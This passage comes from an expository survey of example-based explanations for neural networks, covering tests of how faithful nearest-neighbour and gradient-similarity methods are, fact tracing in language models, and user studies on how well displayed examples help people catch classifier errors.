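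Retraining itself is a more likely cause. A network that starts from different random weights, or sees the examples in a different order, gives different answers to some queries even on identical training data. If the neighbours had supported the CIFAR-10 predictions, removing them should have increased the error. Instead, the error fell for about 70% of the test images, and the average error fell for every number of neighbours removed. The retrained networks therefore seem to have differed from the original for some other reason, which Yadav and Chaudhuri do not explain.

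The experiment had no control, so it can't separate the effect of removing the neighbours from that of retraining. A control would have been to retrain the network several times with nothing removed, and again with 1 to 20 random images of the same class removed. If 21% of the labels had changed in those runs too, removing the neighbours would have had no measurable effect of its own.

The MNIST results are easier to interpret. Removing as many as 20 neighbours and retraining changed at most 1% of the labels, and some of those changes may also have been chance. Almost none of the predictions depended on those neighbours being in the training set. The average error rose by 0.009 when one neighbour was removed and by 0.034 when 20 were, but the errors varied so much between images that this increase with the number removed could easily be chance.

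Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining examples contain enough information to replace the ones they removed. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so the 9s may be essential as a group even if removing any 20 of them changes nothing. A removal test on a few neighbours can't detect this shared effect, so it doesn't show that the neighbours were irrelevant.

The comparison with influential examples is weaker still. To save time, Yadav and Chaudhuri used 100 test images and looked for influential examples in a random sample of 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, such a sample contains on average only 0.4 of the 20 most influential training images. They also froze every layer except the last, which may explain why no MNIST labels changed. They attribute the lack of a difference between the two methods to the sampling, and rightly call for a larger study.

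### Similar activations or similar gradients

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 ways of choosing the most relevant training example. One was the cosine similarity of gradients, which is high when training on either of two examples would move the network's weights in nearly the same direction.

For the weights of the last layer, the measure has a simple form. Let $r(x)$ be the list of the network's class probabilities for $x$, with 1 subtracted from the probability of its label. Then

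$$\cos\big(g(q), g(x)\big) = \cos\big(r(q), r(x)\big)\,\cos\big(h(q), h(x)\big).$$

The first factor compares the errors on the two examples, so it depends on their labels. The query's true label is unknown, so the program uses the network's prediction instead. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the activation vectors.

Hanawa and colleagues set three tests:

- **Model randomisation:** the ranking of the training examples should change when an untrained network with random weights replaces the trained one. If it doesn't, the ranking reflects the data and not the model.
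- **Identical class:** the top example should have the label that the network predicted for the query.
- **Identical subclass:** they randomly merged the original classes into two, so that cats and lorries might share a label. For a cat, the top example should be another cat.

They ran these tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements, with 500 queries each time and ten repetitions. Each score below is the average fraction of queries that passed.

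| Measure of relevance | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, normalised | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
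| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the cosine of gradients is probably the best choice in practice. On the class test, it clearly did better than distance in the last hidden layer, but the form of the measure guarantees much of that success. The measure is a product of two factors. With two classes, the first is 1 if the training label matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't. Many networks have no negative activations, so the second factor can't be negative. An example with the other label then never scores above zero, so it can't come first if any example with the matching label does.

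This resembles the output-weighted activations in the 2019 comparison, which also contained the predicted class. A measure can therefore score higher on the class test by using the prediction to choose the evidence for that prediction.

The subclass test is more informative, because the label doesn't distinguish a cat from a lorry when both belong to the same merged class. The first factor alone did no better than chance on this test. Gradients still scored higher than the last hidden layer, 0.753 to 0.636. But the cosine over all hidden layers scored 0.738, so most of this advantage may come from using information from the whole network. The averages also cover different sets of models, since the hidden-layer measures don't apply to the six models without a hidden layer.

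The size of the advantage also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with 72% accuracy passed the class test 78% of the time using the cosine similarity of its last hidden layer, and 99% of the time using gradients. MobileNetV2, which had 89% accuracy, passed almost every time using the hidden layer. When a network separates the classes well, the nearest neighbours in its hidden layer have the right label even without gradients.

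Influence functions did badly for a different reason. The formula is a dot product, so a training example with a very large gradient can rank first for almost any query. If one example's gradient is ten times as long as another's, it gets the same score with a cosine of 0.1 as the other gets with a cosine of 1. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few such examples appeared repeatedly, whatever the query's class. Normalising the lengths, as in the sixth row of the table, raised the class score from 0.372 to 0.779.

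Influence functions can score low here even when they measure influence correctly. A training image of a dog can help a network recognise a fish, but the class test counts that as a failure. Hanawa and colleagues say that the class and subclass tests measure plausibility, meaning whether the explanation would convince a user. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and they describe it as a minimal requirement.

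The last hidden layer met even that requirement less clearly than the word "passed" suggests. On a dataset of image segments, the rankings from the trained and untrained networks had a correlation of about 0.6 for both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Much of the ranking there must have come from similarities in the inputs, which even random weights preserve. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was below 0.1, so how much the method depends on training can vary widely between datasets. With all the hidden layers together, the correlation reached 0.79 on MNIST, which should concern anyone who searches many layers at once, as Deep k-NN does.

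These experiments used small networks, the largest with 2.2 million weights. Hanawa and colleagues couldn't test influence functions on that one because the calculation took too long.

### Guessing the prediction from the neighbour

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that require no retraining. *Consistency* is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. *Sufficiency* is the probability that an input gets the same prediction as the query if the query's explanation also applies to it, even if that input's own explanation would be different.

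Suppose that the program explains each tumour by its single nearest training case, and that ten new tumours have the same nearest case. The network calls eight of them malignant and two benign. For each of the eight, the consistency is 0.8, and for each of the two it is 0.2. The average is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.68.$$

The consistency, 68% here, is how often somebody would guess the network's prediction correctly from this neighbour alone if they guessed "malignant" at random 80% of the time. Somebody who always guessed "malignant" after seeing this case would be right 80% of the time.

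Judging sufficiency also requires deciding when a training case applies to a tumour for which the program didn't show it. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two rules. The first applies the case to every tumour that has it as its nearest neighbour, but a doctor couldn't check this without access to all the stored cases. The second applies it to every tumour within a fixed distance, which is easier to check and prevents a distant case from applying just because it is the nearest.

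Both measures are hard to estimate for lists of neighbours. If the program shows ten neighbours from a training set of 50,000, two queries will hardly ever have the same list, so there are few or no pairs to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5. In an experiment on film reviews, they highlighted the whole review as the explanation for each prediction. The true consistency was 1, but their estimate was 0 because no two reviews were the same.

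They also tested k-NN classifiers that explained their predictions by their own neighbours. Such a system is perfectly consistent by definition, since the same neighbours always produce the same prediction. But confirming this took more queries as the number of neighbours or the size of the training set grew.

One remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same, for example by recording only how many of the ten neighbours had each label. But the choice of what to ignore can change the result a great deal. SHAP, which scores how much each input feature contributed, had an estimated consistency of 0.02 on census data. The estimate rose to 0.95 after Dasgupta and colleagues cut the scores to one decimal place.

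High consistency also doesn't show whether the case affected the prediction. A program could show one stock photograph of a malignant tumour with every prediction of "malignant" and one of a benign tumour with every prediction of "benign". Its consistency would be perfect, because anyone could tell the prediction from the photograph. But the photographs would give no information about the particular tumour being classified, and the network might never have trained on either of them.

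### Tracing facts in language models

A language model that completes "The capital of Latvia is" with "Riga" may have been trained on thousands of documents that state this fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tests whether a program can find them, using sentences already annotated with the facts they express. Each query is a sentence with part of a fact hidden, and the correct answers are the training sentences that express the same fact.

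The test compares methods that use the model's gradients or activations with BM25, a standard formula from search engines that doesn't use the model at all. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A word counts for more if it appears in few documents. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which compares influence and similarity directly, gives the version

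$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_i + 0.5}{n_i + 0.5}\right) d_i}{k_1\!\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar D}\right) + d_i}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $d_i$ are how many times word $i$ appears in the query and the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_i$ is the number of documents that contain the word. The document's length is $|d|$, the average document length is $\bar D$, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants.

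Suppose that "Riga" appears in 100 of a collection's million documents and "capital" in 100,000. If each word occurs once in a document of average length and $k_1$ is 1.2, "Riga" adds about 4.2 to the document's score and "capital" about 1.0. A document that expresses the fact in entirely different words scores zero.

BM25 nevertheless found the correct sentences more precisely than the methods with access to the model. The test counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it, and BM25 suits that task well because it retrieves sentences by shared words. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the other methods than it appears.

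*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compares four methods: BM25; Gecko, which compares texts by embeddings from a separate model; TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method; and TrackStar, a new one that adjusts the gradients and scales them to the same length. TrackStar was best at finding the examples that influenced the model's predictions, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A user who wants to check an answer may therefore need different passages from a developer who wants to know where it came from.

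Gecko's neighbours are close in its own representation space, not in that of the language model whose answer needs explaining. They may be excellent evidence for or against the answer, but we can't infer from their closeness how the language model represents them.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee useful evidence either. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives the example of a query stating that Alloy Digital's network has a monthly reach of more than 100 million unique visitors. The first passage that BM25 retrieved gave a figure of over 221 million, which supports the statement. The second gave over 95 million for Alloy's media platforms, which *FASTTRACK* counts as a contradiction, and the third was unrelated. The second passage shares words such as "Alloy", "reach" and "visitors" with the query, and BM25 scores those matches without checking whether the figure supports the statement. BM25 also found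 far fewer of the right passages when the researchers rephrased the queries.

Gradient-based methods can also match examples by form rather than content. The researchers found that TracIn, another gradient-based method, missed training examples that contained the right fact but posed the question differently. They think that examples with the same hidden word produce similar gradients, even if they concern different facts. Two sentences whose hidden last word is "Paris" might therefore match, although one is about the capital of France and the other about somebody's birthplace.

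OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. An exact match is easy to verify, and a long, unusual one is good evidence that the model was trained on the passage. It is weaker evidence that a particular document produced the answer, since the same sentence may appear in hundreds of others, and the model may have put together a common phrase from many sources. If the model learned a fact from one document but expresses it in new words, an exact search will miss that document.

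## What people do with example explanations

A neighbour's effect on a prediction may not match how much it helps the person who sees it. Researchers who test explanations on people may measure any of four outcomes: whether people like the explanation (for example, find it good, convincing or fair), whether they trust the system, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions, such as accepting a network's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

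People can rate an example explanation highly even though it makes them worse at noticing the model's errors. This will happen if showing a similar case makes every answer more convincing, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Cases against rules

In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey tested past cases as explanations on people. Gates and Leake believe this was the first such experiment (*Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, where CBR stands for case-based reasoning). The 37 participants saw predictions of whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. Cases did much better than rules. Nugent and Cunningham later cited this result when they called real training cases a powerful and convincing form of explanation. However, the ratings measure persuasion,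 which is only an advantage when the prediction is right.

Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, describe a program that advises on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. It supported each recommendation with an earlier patient's case, a text pointing out the relevant similarities and an estimate of its confidence. They report that these additions made the program more useful to practitioners.

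According to Gates and Leake, 106 domain experts reported their confidence in this program and judged how appropriate its cases were. Another 14 experts compared the nearest neighbour with a case chosen to be closer to the decision boundary. The experts preferred the case closer to the boundary for bronchiolitis, but participants in two other domains, one of them blood alcohol, did not. These opinions about explanations don't show whether doctors who saw the cases admitted the right patients to hospital.

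Such tests were rare. Of the 16 projects on explaining case-based systems that Gates and Leake categorised, five included a study with people. One of these, on breast cancer, had 11 users, and another, on a system for designing tablets, had two. Keane and Kenny wrote in 2019 that fewer than five of the papers they had examined adequately tested whether cases make a model easier to interpret, and called this "the embarrassment of user testing".

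### Nearest images against heatmaps

In a much larger experiment, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured decisions. Each participant saw a photograph, a network's answer and the network's confidence score, and had to say whether the answer was right. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, which the program found by Euclidean distance in the network's last convolutional layer. The other three groups saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered:

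- GradCAM calculates the heatmap from the network's gradients and activations.
- Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's score for its answer.
- Salient-object detection marks the main object in the picture without consulting the network at all.

Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who failed a set of easy check questions, which left 161 participants for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories, and 159 for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant judged 30 images. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements.

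| Shown with the answer | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Score and salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Score and three nearest images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest images did best, significantly better than GradCAM and salient-object detection. On dogs, they did significantly worse than the confidence score alone. What people already knew probably explains the difference. In one ImageNet example, the network mistook a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, for a lorikeet. The three neighbours were all lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the answer was wrong. When the network confused two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours looked right to non-experts.

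The design also gives some evidence that nearness matters. Before each question, every participant saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The nearest-image group did better on ImageNet than people whose only examples were these random ones, but it also saw twice as many examples, which may account for part of the difference.

The percentages in the table come from an artificial mix of images. A third of the network's answers were right, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were mistakes on adversarial examples. Someone who rejected every answer would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups that judged dogs.

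Nguyen and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for ordinary images, giving each kind of image the weight it has in the original dataset. For comparison, they had a program accept every answer whose confidence score was above a fixed threshold. On dogs, people shown the nearest images now did best, at 82.9%, against 81.1% for the program. On ImageNet, the program scored 80.8%, people shown only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those also shown the nearest images did about four points better still. The harm to people judging dogs came largely from the adversarial images, where any explanation tended to make them agree with the network's mistake.

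Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM were right 68.0% of the time. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the six did no better than the general public had with the same display. Knowing how the search works apparently gave them little advantage.

### Error rates and matching parts

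Kenny, Ford and colleagues published a 2021 study of examples and error rates with 184 participants. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, report that the examples mainly changed how people thought about the system's misclassifications. In related experiments, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports that people found a classifier less trustworthy, less correct and less reasonable once its error rate rose above about 4%. Even a good classifier of bird species can be wrong on more than 10% of photographs, so its users might well distrust it whatever examples they see.

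When the network is wrong, a whole training image may not show why. A viewer has to guess which part of the image the network matched. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, mark the matching parts with boxes. The display resembles ProtoPNet's, but the method works on an ordinary trained network:

1. The program takes the grid of vectors from the last convolutional layer and finds the position that contributes most to the predicted class.
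2. It retrieves the 50 nearest training images and their grids.
3. In each of these, it keeps only the positions with more than a fifth of the importance of that image's most important position.
4. Among the positions that remain, it finds the vector closest to the query's and draws a box around both parts.

The third step prevents the program from matching the query to unimportant background, but the program can still show background that was important to the network. A second version of the method first divides the image into irregular regions. In one example from this version, the network mistook a zebra for a fence. The display matched patches of blue background and grass to training images of fences, showing that the network had learned to associate that scenery with fences.

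Kenny and colleagues tested the boxes on 163 people. Each person saw 24 images that the network had misclassified, 12 with a neighbour alone and 12 with a neighbour and boxes. About half the participants saw boxes with one set of 12, and the rest saw them with the other set. Everyone also saw eight correctly classified images, to check attention. Participants rated how correct each answer was from 1 to 5.

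Kenny and colleagues conclude that the boxes calibrated people's sense of correctness on ambiguous images and that neighbours alone did not, but the evidence is thin. They first compared the two sets with boxes, which averaged 1.93 and 1.77. But the sets contained different photographs, and people rated one set higher in general, so this difference doesn't show that the boxes had any effect.

Kenny and colleagues then picked out the ambiguous images, those whose wrong answers people had rated above 2 on average. One was a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". In one set, the four ambiguous images had an average rating of 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The analysis was unplanned and used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The p-value was 0.036, but would be about 0.07 with the usual two-tailed test. They report no such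 difference for the three ambiguous images in the other set.

A rise of 0.2 points seems reasonable for the pot pie, since the picture did contain lemons. But evidence that boxes improve calibration should also show that people rate clear mistakes no higher than before. And every participant saw a neighbour with every image, so the experiment can't measure the effect of neighbours alone. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on more ambiguous images.

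### Neighbours from several classes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen took all three neighbours from the class the network predicted, which hides the alternatives. If a network calls a bird a Caspian tern, the five nearest Caspian terns in the training set will usually look a lot like the bird, and a viewer who doesn't know the other terns has no reason to disagree.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead showed the nearest image from each of the network's five most probable classes. They call these images probable-class nearest neighbours. Both displays contain five images, but the second shows the viewer which other species could be confused with the bird.

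The researchers tested 60 people from their own institution who were not bird experts. Of these, 33 saw images from the predicted class and 27 saw images from the five probable classes. Each person judged 30 photographs, drawn from a pool in which the network was right on half.

| | Predicted class only | Five probable classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the network's right answers | 91.0% | 79.8% |
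| Rejected its wrong answers | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct judgements overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People accepted more than three-quarters of the network's mistakes when they saw images from the predicted class, and about half when they saw images from five classes. With five classes, they also rejected twice as many correct predictions, so part of the improvement probably came from people being warier in general.

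In practice, such a network is right far more than half the time. This one was right on 88.6% of the test photographs. If people behaved the same way at that rate, their decisions on 1,000 photographs would look like this:

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 80 | 89 | 169 |
| Five probable classes | 179 | 58 | 237 |
| Accepting every answer | 0 | 114 | 114 |

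On this calculation, showing images from several classes increases the total number of errors, and both groups do worse than somebody who always trusts the network. Showing five classes would still be better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may be true when diagnosing tumours but is hardly true when identifying birds. It would again lead to fewer total errors only if the network was wrong on about 30% of the images.

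The experiment also had no group without examples, so it shows which display is better for catching mistakes but not whether either is better than showing no examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried letting a program choose between the probable classes. When it chose the class whose nearest image was most similar to the query in the network's hidden layer, it was right on only 60.2% of the birds, compared with 85.8% for the network alone. A second network, trained to judge whether two photographs show the same species, was right on 87.7%. Distance in the hidden layer was therefore a poor guide to choosing between species that look alike. Ranking the five images by this distance would mislead users, who do better to compare the details of the birds.

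Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested a similar idea with the blood-alcohol data, but measured participants' opinions instead of their decisions. The 89 participants each saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation. The first showed the most similar past case. The second and third also compared that case with the query, one in a table and the other in text. The fourth showed the nearest case on each side of the legal limit.

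On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the nearest case alone about 0.3 points higher than the pair of opposing cases, both for how convincing it was and for how much they would trust the system after seeing it. The comparison table and text did not significantly change the ratings compared with the nearest case alone.

Gates and colleagues expected the opposing case to improve the ratings, and they treat the result as a disadvantage of showing it. But half the predictions were wrong, so people had good reason to be less convinced. In the bird experiment, people who saw the alternatives also became more doubtful, and they caught more than twice as many mistakes. If designers choose displays by how convincing users find them, they will tend to remove the cases that would have helped users notice errors.

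One compromise is to show an opposing case only when the prediction is uncertain. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) studied how cases affect users' confidence. According to Gates and Leake, the study's display added an opposing case whenever the program's confidence fell below a threshold. The idea is promising, but only 12 people took part, so it still needs a larger test. Doyle and colleagues had likewise found that opposing cases made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

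### Fairness and persuasion

People react differently when the prediction is a judgement about a person. Dodge reports that Binns and colleagues (2018) compared four ways of explaining such decisions:

- A case-based explanation describes a similar person and what happened to her. An insurance customer, for example, learns about Claire, who is 38, drives 850 miles a month and had an accident the following year.
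- A demographic explanation gives the outcomes of everyone who shares some attribute.
- An input-influence explanation lists how strongly each factor counts for or against.
- A sensitivity explanation states which change in a person's details would have changed the decision.

Participants who saw case-based explanations judged the decision less appropriate and the process less fair than those who saw sensitivity explanations. The effect appeared mainly when the same participants could compare several explanation styles.

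In 2019, Dodge and his colleagues found the same pattern with explanations of predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend. Some participants objected that they learned little from the cases about how the program reached its conclusion. Others thought there were too few cases. One called a prediction unfair because the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom only slightly more than half had reoffended.

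That participant was right about the numbers. The ten people identical to the defendant Iliana, six of whom had reoffended, were also too few. If they are a random sample of people like her, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%. "Identical" is also misleading, because it covers only the features recorded in the dataset. Dodge points out that two people who match on all of them may differ greatly on something that nobody recorded. For Claire, this could be how much she drinks.

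These results can equally count in favour of case-based explanation, though Dodge treats them as a reason to avoid it. An explanation that reveals how little evidence supports a decision *should* make people think the decision less fair. The influence list may have seemed fairer partly because it doesn't show how many people the program learned from. A study of which explanation serves defendants better would have to test whether people recognise unfair decisions, rather than ask how fair the decisions feel.

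His objection about persuasion is harder to answer. He quotes a study by van der Waa and colleagues, who compared rules, examples and no explanation. Both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved performance on the task. They also measured how well people understood the system, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people could predict its behaviour. Rules improved understanding slightly, but the researchers report no such benefit from examples. They suggest that both kinds of explanation cover only a single decision, not the reasoning behind it.

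People in the bird experiment also tended to accept wrong answers. Showing them examples from several classes reduced this problem but made them doubt right answers more. None of these studies tested this approach on decisions about people. For Iliana, it would mean showing individual defendants who reoffended and others who did not, which might help people judge the prediction but would also expose more defendants' records.

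### Useful neighbours and faithful neighbours

People can do well on all the decision tests above even if the neighbours don't faithfully reflect how the network works. A person deciding whether a bird is a lorikeet needs to know about lorikeets, and any good picture of one can help. Salient-object detection, one of the heatmap methods, doesn't use the network at all, so it can't explain the prediction. Yet people who used it on ordinary ImageNet photographs also did better than people who had only the confidence score, perhaps simply because it drew their attention to the right object.

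The same can happen with neighbours. In the bee-eater example, the program searched only images of lorikeets, so the display may have left out nearer images of other birds, just as the basketball photograph's display may have left out other sports. The bee-eater display still helped, because the lorikeets looked so different from the bird in the photograph. A museum's reference pictures of lorikeets might have helped as much, even though the network had not been trained on them.

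A faithful neighbour can mislead people because it reflects the network's mistake. A network often confuses two breeds of dog because they look alike and it represents them alike. The neighbours it retrieves are then dogs that most people would confuse too. The 0s that Kenny and Keane's program retrieved for a misread 6 could mislead in the same way. A viewer who could not read the digit and had to judge the program's answer would see three matching examples labelled 0 and probably agree with it.

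A prediction's nearest training examples can help developers find the cause of a known error. Users who don't yet know whether the prediction is wrong find these examples most persuasive when they would make the same mistake as the network.
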